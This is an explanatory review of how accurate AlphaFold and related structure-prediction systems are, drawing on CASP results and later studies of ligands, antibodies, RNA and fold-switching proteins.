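Most headlines left these limits out. A typical example is MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). The journalists were not solely to blame, because CASP's own title presented the whole challenge as solved, and the limits appeared only in a quotation and a footnote. DeepMind's announcement also said that CASP's organisers had recognised AlphaFold as a solution to the grand challenge.

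At that point nobody outside DeepMind could run the system. CASP expects conference speakers to describe their methods about as fully as a published paper would. Moult and colleagues say DeepMind did not reach that level in 2020, and they acknowledge that the delay in publishing details caused controversy. DeepMind published the full method and code in 2021, and by then Baker's group had reported similar accuracy with its own deep-learning system. The blind test had established that the predictions were accurate, but other scientists needed the publication to check how the system produced them.

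Biologists also need to know which predictions to trust. Earlier in 2020, CASP participants worked together to model ten coronavirus proteins whose structures were unknown. They collected many predictions, including some from AlphaFold, and used other programs to estimate which were most accurate. The programs largely disagreed. When laboratories later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's predictions were by far the best, but only one program had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and only for one protein. AlphaFold 2's estimates of its own errors were much better, scoring 0.91 out of 1 in CASP14 on CASP's measure of such estimates.

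### Is a typical prediction as accurate as an experiment?

In February 2022, four structural biologists, Peter Moore, Wayne Hendrickson, Richard Henderson and Axel Brunger, argued in a letter to Science that the protein-folding problem was not yet solved. They agreed that AlphaFold was far better than earlier methods. Like Chen and colleagues, they wanted a solution to start from physics and chemistry, but they also objected that AlphaFold's predictions were not accurate enough.

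Crystallographers describe the detail in their data by its resolution, where a smaller number of ångströms means finer detail. The letter estimated that AlphaFold's best predictions were about as accurate as structures measured at a resolution of 4 ångströms or worse, where the path of the chain is usually visible but most side chains are not. This estimate can be consistent with the average error of about 1 ångström that the letter reported for AlphaFold in CASP14, because resolution and error are different quantities. A crystallographer has many measurements and knows a lot about how atoms bond, so a structure from data at 3 ångströms can have errors in atom positions well below 1 ångström.

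In *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*, the crystallographer John Helliwell tested the 4-ångström estimate on an enzyme he had worked on in the 1970s. He took AlphaFold's prediction of the human version and refined it against 2-ångström X-ray data from the sheep version. Refinement means adjusting a structure until the X-ray pattern it would produce matches the measured one. The remaining mismatch was 21%, which is normal for good data, and the electron density map even showed where a sulfate ion and water molecules belonged.

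Helliwell's result shows that the prediction was a very good starting point, and he estimates that it would have saved about a year of his doctorate. The result is weaker evidence of the prediction's accuracy, because refinement moves the atoms. The test was also not blind, because other researchers had published the sheep structure in 1995, long before AlphaFold's training data ended. The system could therefore have learned from a structure closely related to the one it was predicting.

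Terwilliger and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They used AlphaFold to predict 215 crystal structures from their sequences. The structures came from a six-month period in 2021 and 2022, after AlphaFold's training data ended. To judge whether the predictions or the published structures were right, they used maps of electron density, which show where an X-ray experiment found the atoms. For 102 of the proteins, they had good maps computed without the published structure. They had used AlphaFold's predictions to help make these maps, which if anything should have favoured AlphaFold.

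They also measured how much experiments normally disagree, using 926 pairs of high-resolution structures, each pair showing the same protein in two different kinds of crystal. The protein has different neighbouring molecules in each crystal, so the comparison accounts for distortion by the crystal as well as measurement error.

| | AlphaFold prediction and crystal structure | Two crystal structures of the same protein |
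|---|---|---|
| Median RMSD of the backbone | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| The same, after removing gradual distortion | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Backbone atoms more than 2 Å apart (for AlphaFold, only where it was most confident) | 10% | 5% |
| Side chains in a clearly different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains incompatible with the X-ray data | 7% | 2% |

The extra error in the backbone comes largely from gentle bending over long distances and from domains in slightly wrong positions. After Terwilliger and colleagues corrected for this, AlphaFold's predictions matched the crystal structures as closely as those structures matched each other. The side chains are a bigger problem, because AlphaFold put at least 7% of them in positions the data clearly ruled out. It did no better on residues that the laboratories had singled out in their papers, usually for their role in the protein's function. Someone designing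 a drug to fit against those residues would need to check them by experiment.

The proteins in this study were relatively favourable for AlphaFold. Its confidence scores were very high for 86% of their residues, compared with 36% of residues across all human proteins. Many of the low-confidence regions in human proteins probably have no fixed structure, so low scores may be appropriate there.

The comparison undermines the use of a GDT_TS of 90 as the threshold for experimental accuracy. That score corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.5 ångströms, more than twice the typical difference between two good crystal structures. AlphaFold's predictions were competitive with poorer experiments, and sometimes with good ones, but the typical prediction is clearly less accurate than a good crystal structure. The organisers' observation that some CASP14 predictions may have been better than the measurements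 could still hold, because several of those measurements came from NMR or low-resolution data, which Terwilliger and colleagues did not study.

### The organisers' case for calling it solved

Moult and colleagues defend a claim about structure prediction and not about every question in protein folding. They discuss two conditions that some critics would add. One is that a solution must not depend on related sequences, because a real protein folds without knowing its relatives. The other is that it must include the folding process. (Folding@home's *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance*, from a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, makes a similar objection about the process.)

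The organisers point out that in CASP14, unlike in 2016 and 2018, the best scores on the hardest targets did not fall as the number of related sequences got smaller. DeepMind's larger test did find lower accuracy with fewer than about 30 related sequences, but some predictions were very accurate even with only one sequence. This was a reasonable reply in 2020, though later rounds gave more reason to think that related sequences still matter.

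They argue that a method can predict a protein's final structure without modeling how the protein folds. In their view, the funnel-shaped energy landscape guides a protein well enough that it doesn't need a specific folding route, an idea that came from Levinthal's puzzle. They add that researchers have designed many new proteins that fold properly without designing a folding route for them.

Finally, they argue that the network can't merely be matching patterns, because the possible arrangements of atoms vastly outnumber the structures in the Protein Data Bank. But they also doubt that it has learned physical forces in the usual sense. Two of the CASP14 targets contain zinc atoms, and AlphaFold 2 modelled the surrounding parts accurately even though its input didn't include the zinc. This counts against the idea that the network calculates the forces on the chain, because those forces would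 be different without the zinc. It seems more likely that AlphaFold 2 has learned what such sites look like in measured structures.

The organisers' narrow claim is well supported for the fold and most of the backbone, but their phrase "atomic accuracy" is harder to justify for side chains.

### Single proteins in CASP15 and CASP16

In CASP15, in 2022, assessors judged all single-chain predictions together for the first time, whether or not a template existed, because AlphaFold 2 had made that division much less relevant. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found no stand-out group, and most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Many of them had put particular effort into finding more related sequences. The hardest targets typically had no template and few related sequences, so accuracy still partly depended on having them, even though that dependence had seemed to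 disappear in 2020. Side-chain predictions could also still be improved.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues compare the highest GDT_TS that any group achieved on each evaluation unit in successive CASP rounds. The median of these scores was already above 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022, and hardly rose in CASP16 in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out. There were fewer bad predictions, however. AlphaFold 3 and ColabFold, the public server that runs AlphaFold 2, had the same median score, but ColabFold scored more than 10 points lower than AlphaFold 3 on seven targets, three of which were viral proteins.

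The CASP16 assessors, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, reported that every target's fold had been found. In their conference slides, *Analysis and evaluation of CASP16 protein monomer predictions*, they describe the folding problem for single proteins as still "solved" (quotation marks theirs) and the progress beyond AlphaFold 3 as "seemingly incremental (sorry!)". In the abstract of their written assessment, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, they use the slightly more cautious phrase "nearly solved".

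Large proteins were the main weakness. The best prediction scored below 90 on 21 evaluation units, and 18 of these came from proteins of at least 500 residues. Yuan and colleagues also found mistakes in irregular regions and in proteins that change shape when they bind a partner. Most groups predicted the wrong shape for one target, a piece cut from a long viral protein. The assessors suspect that the piece folds differently on its own than within the whole protein. Current methods are known to handle both such cuts and destabilising mutations poorly.

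The two groups of experts differ somewhat over what else makes a protein hard to predict. Yuan and colleagues list viral proteins and proteins with few related sequences as difficult. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that viral proteins were only slightly harder over recent rounds and that the number of related sequences had a minor effect, but they caution that very few targets had only a handful of relatives. CASP16 may have contained too few of these proteins to settle the question.

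Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the scores have levelled off because the predictions for most proteins already agree with experiments as closely as measurement error allows. This is probably part of the explanation, since it fits the pattern of fewer failures without better top scores, and a CASP16 assessor could suggest corrections to three of the measured structures. But GDT_TS is a poor test of this idea because it leaves out side chains and does not register improvements below 1 ångström. Terwilliger and colleagues found clear room for improvement in those details, although they tested AlphaFold 2 and not the systems of 2024.

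A biologist also can't expect to match the highest scores in each round, because those scores combine the best predictions for each target, chosen after the experimental structure is known. The CASP16 assessors describe choosing between predictions as a persistent weakness of most groups. The best single method, Yang-Server, scored slightly below the combined result.

### CASP17's harder targets

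For CASP17, in 2026, the Protein Structure Prediction Center put single proteins in a category for difficult proteins and complexes, which Ronan Keegan of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory assesses. The category concentrates on membrane proteins, proteins with few related sequences, and proteins and complexes of more than 1,000 amino acids. Membrane proteins had been no harder to predict than others in recent rounds, but that finding was based on only 15 evaluation units.

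The groups met in Rome at the end of November to discuss the results. According to Mao and Yang, the team from Nankai University and the supercomputer centre in Tianjin came first for single proteins in both the combined score and overall structural accuracy. Its system, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their answers. That approach addresses the difficulty of choosing between predictions, which the assessors had criticised in 2024.

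Mao and Yang report the team's rank but not its scores. Ranking first shows that EnsembleFold did better than its rivals, but not whether large proteins or those with few relatives have become easier to predict. Since the 2026 targets were deliberately harder, a fair test of progress would be to run the 2024 methods on them and measure how much better the new methods score.

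## Whether AlphaFold works on molecules unlike those it learned from

AlphaFold could have achieved its CASP scores in two ways. It may have learned general rules about how atoms pack together, which would also hold for unfamiliar molecules. Or it may recognise patterns that already occur in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), in which case its accuracy should fall as molecules become less like those in the archive. The difference matters most to people who design drugs or study new viruses, because the PDB contains few molecules like theirs.

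Researchers have tested this by giving the systems unfamiliar molecules and by altering familiar ones so that the right answer changes. AlphaFold usually finds the fold of a single protein even when it has no related structure to copy. Its results on drug-like molecules, antibodies and RNA look much more like pattern recognition.

### New folds

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6 on CASP's main score for targets with no usable template or almost none. That seems to be strong evidence that it learned general rules of folding, but Jeffrey Skolnick and colleagues offered another explanation in 2021. They argued that the PDB already contains practically every fold a single protein domain can take, and that AlphaFold 2 is a very sophisticated way of recognising which fold a sequence has. Unrelated proteins can share an overall shape, so if this argument is right, most of CASP's hardest targets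 had shapes that were already in the PDB, even though their sequences were new.

James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function. An energy function assigns a number to each shape a molecule could take, and the natural shape should have one of the lowest numbers. They gave AlphaFold candidate structures of varying accuracy without any related sequences, and its confidence scores ranked the candidates very well. They concluded that AlphaFold needs related sequences mainly to find roughly the right shape among the vast number possible.

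Both arguments could be partly right. A network trained on an archive that contains nearly every fold could learn what a well-packed protein looks like and use this knowledge to rank candidates. It is still unclear whether its ranking would also work for a shape outside the archive. If Skolnick's group is right, few such shapes exist in nature to test it on.

Ranking shapes for a given sequence is also easier than predicting whether the sequence would fold at all. AlphaFold kept predicting the normal fold of the small protein Gbeta1 after mutations that should have destroyed that fold, so what it has learned is at best a partial substitute for the forces that make proteins fold.

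Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, accept that AlphaFold 2 generalised to difficult proteins that have no relatives in the PDB. They credit the evolutionary signals in billions of protein sequences, and note that AlphaFold 2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack those signals. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 may depend less on these signals, which would help explain why it beat AlphaFold 2 by a wide margin on three viral proteins in CASP16.

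*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) gives some idea of how much AlphaFold 3 adds to looking up known sequences and structures. It tested how well 12 coding agents, general-purpose AI systems that write and run programs, could predict CASP16 targets without using other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without them. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on targets that had close templates, but scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 on targets for which a template search found nothing.

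AlphaFold 3's advantage was therefore largest where there was no structure to copy, which counts against the simplest version of the memorisation account. It doesn't refute Skolnick's version, because the folds of those targets may still have been in the PDB. CASP16 also had very few orphan proteins, so the result doesn't settle how well AlphaFold 3 does on them.

### Changing the binding site

AlphaFold 3 and several similar programs can predict a protein's structure together with the position of a small molecule that binds to it. Chemists call the small molecule a ligand, its position and orientation a pose, and the joint prediction co-folding.

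*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four co-folding programs by damaging the places where ligands bind. The main example was the human protein CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. Positively charged amino acids in CDK2 hold ATP in place by its negatively charged tail. All four programs correctly predicted how ATP binds to the unaltered protein, and AlphaFold 3's pose was only 0.2 ångströms from the measured one.

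Masters and colleagues then replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains lay within 3.5 ångströms of the ATP, in three different ways. The first version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, removing the side chains that held the ATP. The second used phenylalanine, filling the pocket with bulky, oily rings. The third replaced each amino acid with one as different as possible in size and polarity.

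No laboratory had measured these altered proteins, so Masters and colleagues used simulations as the source of correct answers. The simulations apply approximate physical forces to the atoms and estimate how often the ligand stays bound.

| Change to CDK2's binding site | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | What the four programs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in the measured pose, or close to it |
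| All 11 amino acids become glycine | 42% | The same way of binding in all four |
| All 11 become phenylalanine | 0% | ATP still fully in the pocket in two programs, and biased towards it in the others |
| All 11 become dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP still in the original site |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the programs. According to the simulations, ATP would still be bound 42% of the time, because it keeps some contacts with the protein's backbone. The other two changes are much better tests because they left a pocket that could no longer hold ATP. The programs still placed ATP there, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

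Because CDK2 with ATP was in the programs' training data, Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex of another protein, MEK1, that was not in that data. Three of the four programs again kept the ligand almost where it had been. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had not predicted the pose correctly even for the undamaged complex. Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. When it had correctly predicted the undamaged complex, it kept the same pose more than half the time after each kind of damage.

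The programs responded somewhat better to changes in the ligand. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups one at a time to a glucose molecule, which makes it bulkier and removes its ability to form hydrogen bonds. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket. Another program, Chai-1, moved it out after the first methyl group. This was probably too early, because the researchers' own simulation gives that molecule an 81% chance of staying bound, though they praise the move as the expected response. When they replaced ATP's negative tail with groups carrying up to three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and a program called Boltz-1 partly displaced the ligand, and only at the highest charge. The other two programs barely moved it.

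A likely reason for the programs' insensitivity is that their inputs hardly change. Most co-folding programs search databases for related sequences and structures before predicting a structure. A protein with 11 altered amino acids still has the same closest relatives, so the search probably returns the same results and the network makes much the same prediction.

Two things limit what these tests show. The programs have to place every atom they are given, so they can't indicate that a ligand doesn't bind, and few users would replace a whole binding site at once. But *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) also lists the effects of mutations among the things current methods handle badly. A prediction that stays the same after a mutation is therefore not reliable evidence that a drug still binds.

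### Sorting ligands by similarity to the training data

Altered proteins show what the programs ignore, but most users work with natural ones. Škrinjar and colleagues built a test set called Runs N' Poses from 2,600 complexes of proteins with ligands. All were released after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off for AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. They compared each complex with the training data and gave it a score from 0 to 100 for its closest match:

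$$\text{similarity}=100\times\text{pocket coverage}\times\text{SuCOS}$$

Pocket coverage is the fraction of the binding pocket that has a counterpart in the training complex. SuCOS measures how much the two ligands overlap in volume and in the placement of their chemical features. If 80% of the pocket has a match and the SuCOS score is 0.6, the similarity is 80 × 0.6 = 48. A complex scores high only if a similar ligand sits in a similar way in a similar pocket. The MEK1 complex that Masters and colleagues used scores about 46.

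Škrinjar and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if the ligand was less than 2 ångströms from its measured pose and its distances to the surrounding protein were mostly right. The success rates of all four programs fell as the complexes became less similar to their training data.

The unfamiliar complexes don't seem to be physically harder than the familiar ones. Škrinjar and colleagues checked this with a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a rigid protein. Given the protein's measured shape and the location of the pocket, the program did about equally well at all levels of similarity. This isn't a fair comparison with AlphaFold 3, though, because a chemist with a new ligand doesn't have the measured shape.

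The trend doesn't seem to come from a few heavily studied proteins. It was the same when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one complex from each group of similar ones, including the largest group, which consists of 171 structures of a single coronavirus enzyme.

They also tried a crude method that copies the ligand's pose from the closest training complex and makes small adjustments. On the complexes most similar to the training data, it did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. Nobody could use this method in practice, because choosing the closest complex requires knowing the answer. But the result shows that copying could account for much of AlphaFold 3's success on those complexes.

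Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the programs "largely memorize ligand poses". That seems slightly too strong, because the programs often succeeded in unfamiliar pockets with ligands that have more than 100 close analogues in the training data, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes use. The programs can apparently apply what they have learned about a common ligand to a new pocket. Most drug-like molecules appear in few structures, so the programs have learned little about them that they could apply.

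More training data of the usual kind may not be enough to make these models work on unfamiliar molecules. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1. As a result, more of the test complexes resembled its training data, but it did no better than Boltz-1 on the complexes that remained unlike anything in that data.

These results also change how to interpret AlphaFold 3's earlier headline figure on a test set called PoseBusters. The model placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms without being told where the pocket was, compared with 38% for the best previous method. Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87% of PoseBusters complexes have a similarity above 50 to the training data. AlphaFold 3's developers had checked for leakage by comparing protein sequences and ligand chemistry, but these comparisons miss many cases in which a ligand binds in nearly the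 same way as in a training complex.

A predicted protein structure can be useful for finding drugs even when the predicted pose of a ligand is unreliable. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches in which researchers docked candidate molecules into both AlphaFold 2's predicted structures and measured ones. The two approaches found similar numbers of new ligands, and the ligands were of similar quality.

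### Ligands in CASP16

CASP16's ligand targets came mostly from drug companies refining compounds for well-known proteins. By the usual standard, a prediction succeeds if it is within 2.5 ångströms of the measured pose. AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 ångström, so it passed easily on most targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this standard is strict enough for a chemist choosing which compound to make next, and consider 1 ångström more realistic. Only about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met that threshold. Some were far off, which raised the average error to nearly 2 ångströms.

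The targets were also relatively easy because the PDB already held structures of the proteins and of fragments of many of the ligands. CASP16 therefore mainly measured performance on familiar complexes. Only one target came from a search for new classes of compound, and one group predicted it accurately.

A drug designer also needs to know how tightly a ligand binds, and CASP16's predictions of this were poor. The assessors scored them with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of ligands is ranked in the right order and −1 when every pair is in the wrong order. The result was 0.42, which means about 71% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. Guessing would give 50%. The predictions did not improve after the organisers supplied the measured structures, so wrong poses were not the main cause of the errors.

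### Antibodies and other complexes

CASP scores predictions of protein complexes partly by how well they reproduce the contacts between chains, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best predictions for each target improved greatly when groups began using AlphaFold for complexes in 2022, and their scores averaged around 0.8 in CASP16. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think measurement error would allow a higher score, though nobody has worked out the maximum.

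More than 30% of the complexes in CASP16 were very difficult, especially those of antibodies bound to their targets. Zhang and colleagues found that each group predicted only about a quarter of these difficult complexes correctly. In *What does AlphaFold3 learn about antigen and nanobody docking*, Hitawala and Gray (2024) ran AlphaFold 3 once per complex and got highly accurate results for 11.0% of antibodies and 11.4% of nanobodies.

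Antibodies are a useful test of whether AlphaFold has learned general rules. Evolution leaves few clues about where an antibody touches its target, but the forces between them are the same as in any other complex. A system that had learned those forces should be accurate without the clues. AlphaFold is much less accurate on antibody complexes, which suggests that it depends heavily on evolutionary clues.

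*Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two ways around the problem. One is to generate very many candidate structures and hope that one is good. The other is to use a network that doesn't rely on shared evolution, as AlphaFold 3's developers did. The kozakovvajda group, which did best on these complexes in CASP16, combined physics-based docking with many AlphaFold runs. Kryshtafovych and colleagues can't tell how much of the group's success came from the physics-based docking.

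CASP17 gave immune complexes a separate category and added T-cell receptors, which immune cells use to recognise infected cells. The organisers wanted targets that did not resemble one another or known structures. Mao and Yang report that the Nankai and Tianjin team ranked first for immune complexes and for complexes overall. The team led in the first stage, before the organisers supplied the number of chains, and in a ranking that combined the two stages. Rankings without scores don't make clear whether anyone did better than in 2024.

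### RNA without templates

RNA predictions are much worse than protein predictions. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and almost every prediction was poor when no related structure was available. The best deep-learning methods were no better than traditional ones. The most accurate group, Vfold, combined AlphaFold 3 with a physics-based method.

RNA chains fold by pairing their bases, the chemical letters of the sequence. In CASP16, the groups correctly predicted most of the standard pairs, which form the double helix, but did very badly on the irregular pairs that help hold the rest of the molecule together. For one typical target, the best prediction contained none of the six irregular pairs in the measured structure and added one that wasn't there.

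Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is probably a lack of training data, since the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. This fits the view that deep learning depends on training on similar molecules. But the traditional methods, which rely more on physics, also failed without templates, so RNA may be inherently harder to predict.

The Protein Structure Prediction Center points out that people had claimed deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA, but results from CASP16 and a later Kaggle contest contradicted those claims. For CASP17, the organisers sought a variety of RNA and DNA targets without known relatives. Mao and Yang report no results for RNA alone, but they say the Nankai and Tianjin team ranked first among the servers for complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA.

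### Whether confidence scores reveal the failures

Wrong predictions do less harm when users can recognise them, as they usually can for single proteins. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) describes a new challenge in CASP16, which was to pick the best five predictions from thousands of AlphaFold structures of the same target. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's own confidence scores were very good at this for single proteins. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the top-scoring prediction was typically only 0.02 worse than the best available, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods.

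Choosing between predictions of complexes is harder. The most successful approach in CASP16 was to pick the prediction that agreed best with all the others. Its pick typically scored about 0.1 lower than the best prediction available, on a similar scale. The approach needs hundreds of predictions, so most biologists could not use it.

For ligands, the scores don't help much in choosing between poses. In Runs N' Poses, each program produced 25 poses per complex, and the one it ranked highest was usually not much better than a random pick. The scores were more useful for judging whether a prediction was right. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so guessing would be correct half the time. Boltz-1's score classified 70 to 90% of predictions correctly, and the other programs' scores less than 75%. The scores were about as informative on unfamiliar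 complexes as on familiar ones.

A high confidence score from AlphaFold 3 did not guarantee that a damaged binding site could still hold the ligand. Among complexes where its confidence was above 80 out of 100, AlphaFold 3 placed 78% of ligands correctly in the intact protein. After the binding site was damaged, it still placed 42 to 52% of them in the original pose, depending on the type of damage.

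The scores are also hard to interpret because each program uses the 0-to-1 scale differently. The best cutoff between right and wrong ligand poses was 0.75 for Chai-1 and 0.99 for Protenix. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) address a similar problem for complexes. They convert AlphaFold's scores into probabilities that a prediction reaches a given quality, based on how often past predictions with each score did so. These probabilities are reliable only for complexes similar to the ones used to calculate them.

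CASP17 was the first CASP to ask groups to estimate the accuracy of their own predictions for ligands, RNA and DNA. The ligand assessor is Janani Durairaj, one of the researchers behind Runs N' Poses.

Masters and colleagues recommend that users also check for overlapping atoms and rerun the predictions with slightly different inputs. Checking for overlaps will catch some bad predictions, but a physically plausible pose can still be wrong. Adding physical constraints to Boltz-1 removed most of the impossible arrangements in Runs N' Poses but didn't make it place ligands more accurately.

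## Whether AlphaFold can predict proteins that change shape

Most CASP targets have one measured structure, and a prediction scores well if it matches that structure. But many proteins take more than one shape, and they often work by changing between them. A transport protein in a cell membrane opens first to one side and then to the other. Some proteins have a drug-binding pocket that is open only part of the time. Others are intrinsically disordered, meaning they have no stable shape, at least until they bind a partner.

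A complete answer for such a protein is a conformational ensemble, the set of shapes that the molecule takes with the share of time it spends in each. The shares depend on free energy. If shapes *A* and *B* have free energies *G<sub>A</sub>* and *G<sub>B</sub>*, then at equilibrium

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=e^{-(G_A-G_B)/RT}$$

where *p* is the share of time and *RT* is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at room temperature. With a difference of just 1 kcal/mol, the protein spends about five times as long in the lower-energy shape, so a small error in the energies makes a large error in the ensemble.

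The hardest cases are fold-switching proteins, which rebuild part of their structure in a different form. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, estimate that they make up perhaps 4 to 5% of all proteins. One of them, KaiB, helps run the daily clock of cyanobacteria. About 40 of its 108 amino acids rearrange when it switches. By day it is mostly in its more stable shape, and at night, in its second shape, it binds another clock protein. Another, RfaH, helps bacteria read certain genes. Its tail starts as a bundle of helices and refolds into a sheet of flat strands when RfaH binds a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme that copies that DNA.

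### A test on 92 fold switchers

Lauren Porter's group at the US National Institutes of Health has run the largest test of AlphaFold on proteins that change shape. The group collected 92 proteins with two measured shapes (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*). Both shapes of every protein were probably in the training data of the AlphaFold 2 version they used, and 78 of the pairs were probably in AlphaFold 3's. The group scored only the part of each protein that switches, because a program can score well on the whole protein by predicting the part that stays the same. A method succeeded if its predictions included both shapes.

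| Method | Proteins with both shapes predicted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3, with binding partners where possible | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF, which hides parts of the sequence alignment from AlphaFold 2 | 7 |
| AlphaFold 2 on single chains | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2's version for complexes | 12 |
| AF-Cluster, which splits the alignment into groups | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

Reaching the combined success rate of 35% took more than 280,000 predicted structures. That rate also overstates how well a biologist could do with a new protein, because they wouldn't know which of the thousands of predictions to believe. AlphaFold's confidence scores made the choice harder. About 30% of all AF-Cluster's predictions matched neither measured shape, but nearly 70% of its highest-ranked predictions matched neither. Chakravarty and colleagues also tried the ranking method that Roney and Ovchinnikov had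 used successfully on ordinary proteins. It picked the more stable of the two shapes half the time, no better than chance.

They then tested seven proteins whose second shape was not in the training data, generating about 280,000 more structures. They counted one success, the relative of RfaH whose tail most resembles that of the *E. coli* version. Both shapes of the *E. coli* version were probably in the training data.

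One success in seven is weak evidence by itself. If the seven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 58%, which includes the 35% from the first test. The count also depends on judgement. AF-Cluster produced both shapes for four of the five RfaH relatives, but with very low confidence, and it produced the helical shape for two other relatives that experiments suggest don't switch. It seems fair not to count these four as successes, since a user couldn't have told the correct predictions from the wrong ones. BCCIPα, a human protein, may not belong in the set. AlphaFold predicted a structure completely different from the measured one, but nobody has shown that BCCIPα switches, and the laboratory measured it while it was attached to another protein. On its own, it might have the shape AlphaFold predicted.

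A smaller experiment gives better evidence of memorisation. Chakravarty and colleagues gave ColabFold the sequence of RfaH's tail without any related sequences, and limited the network to one pass. All 25 predictions were bundles of helices, but in the laboratory the tail on its own folds into a sheet. The helical form occurs in the PDB as part of the whole protein, so the most likely explanation is that the network associates this sequence with a structure from its training.

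### The dispute over AF-Cluster

AF-Cluster came from a puzzling prediction about the protein KaiB. Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2*, noticed that ColabFold predicted the less stable of KaiB's two shapes. It predicted the more stable shape when they gave it only the 50 most closely related sequences, but predicted the less stable one again when they gave it the closest 100.

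AF-Cluster is based on the hypothesis that the alignment of KaiB with its relatives contains two sets of clues from coevolution, the tendency of some columns to vary together. If some of the relatives mostly take one shape and some the other, the alignment will mix the two signals, and AlphaFold 2 will predict the shape with the stronger one. AF-Cluster therefore groups similar sequences and runs AlphaFold 2 separately on each group. For KaiB, its most confident predictions were within 3 ångströms of one measured shape or the other. Random groups of ten sequences produced the stable shape only once in 500 tries. The method also found both shapes of RfaH and of MAD2, a human protein that helps control cell division, but it failed on three other proteins known to switch folds.

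Wayment-Steele and colleagues then tested two predictions by NMR. One was that a little-studied variant of KaiB would favour the second shape, and the measured structure was within 1.9 ångströms of the predicted one. The other was that three mutations would make KaiB from another bacterium favour the second shape. The normal protein was in that shape 11% of the time, and the mutant 86%.

These were real predictions, and the second is impressive because AlphaFold is usually insensitive to mutations. But both of KaiB's shapes were already in the PDB, so the experiments show that the method can sometimes predict which of two known shapes a sequence prefers, not that it can find a shape nobody has measured. Wayment-Steele and colleagues also predicted an unmeasured second shape for Mpt53, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, but they called it putative.

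Porter's group doubted that coevolution explained AF-Cluster's successes. In an early preprint, *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster*, they gave ColabFold the sequence of each protein that AF-Cluster had got right, without any related sequences. Coevolution can't be detected from a single sequence. Even so, the predictions for KaiB and its relatives were on average within 2.0 ångströms of AF-Cluster's, and the one for RfaH's tail was within 1.8. The prediction for MAD2 was a poorer match, at 5.2 ångströms. In 2025 Schafer, Porter and colleagues published a formal challenge in Nature, concluding that coevolution did not drive AF-Cluster's predictions.

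Wayment-Steele and three colleagues replied in the Journal of Molecular Biology the same year. According to Lee and Porter, their opponents in the dispute, the reply concentrated on 12 of 345 sequence groups for RfaH and MAD2. From each of these groups, AlphaFold 2 predicted one of the measured shapes at least half the time. When Wayment-Steele and colleagues shuffled the columns, which should destroy most of the coevolution, AlphaFold 2 got the shapes right less often. They concluded that AlphaFold 2 had been using coevolution.

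Lee and Porter answer that this "misses the point". They want to know whether AlphaFold can predict a second shape that was not in its training data. CFold can test this because Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé built it by retraining AlphaFold 2's network on a version of the PDB without the alternative shapes. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, found that CFold failed to predict the alternative shapes from AF-Cluster's groups. Lee and Porter then ran CFold 100 times on each of the 12 groups in the reply, and none of the 1,200 predicted structures matched an experimental one.

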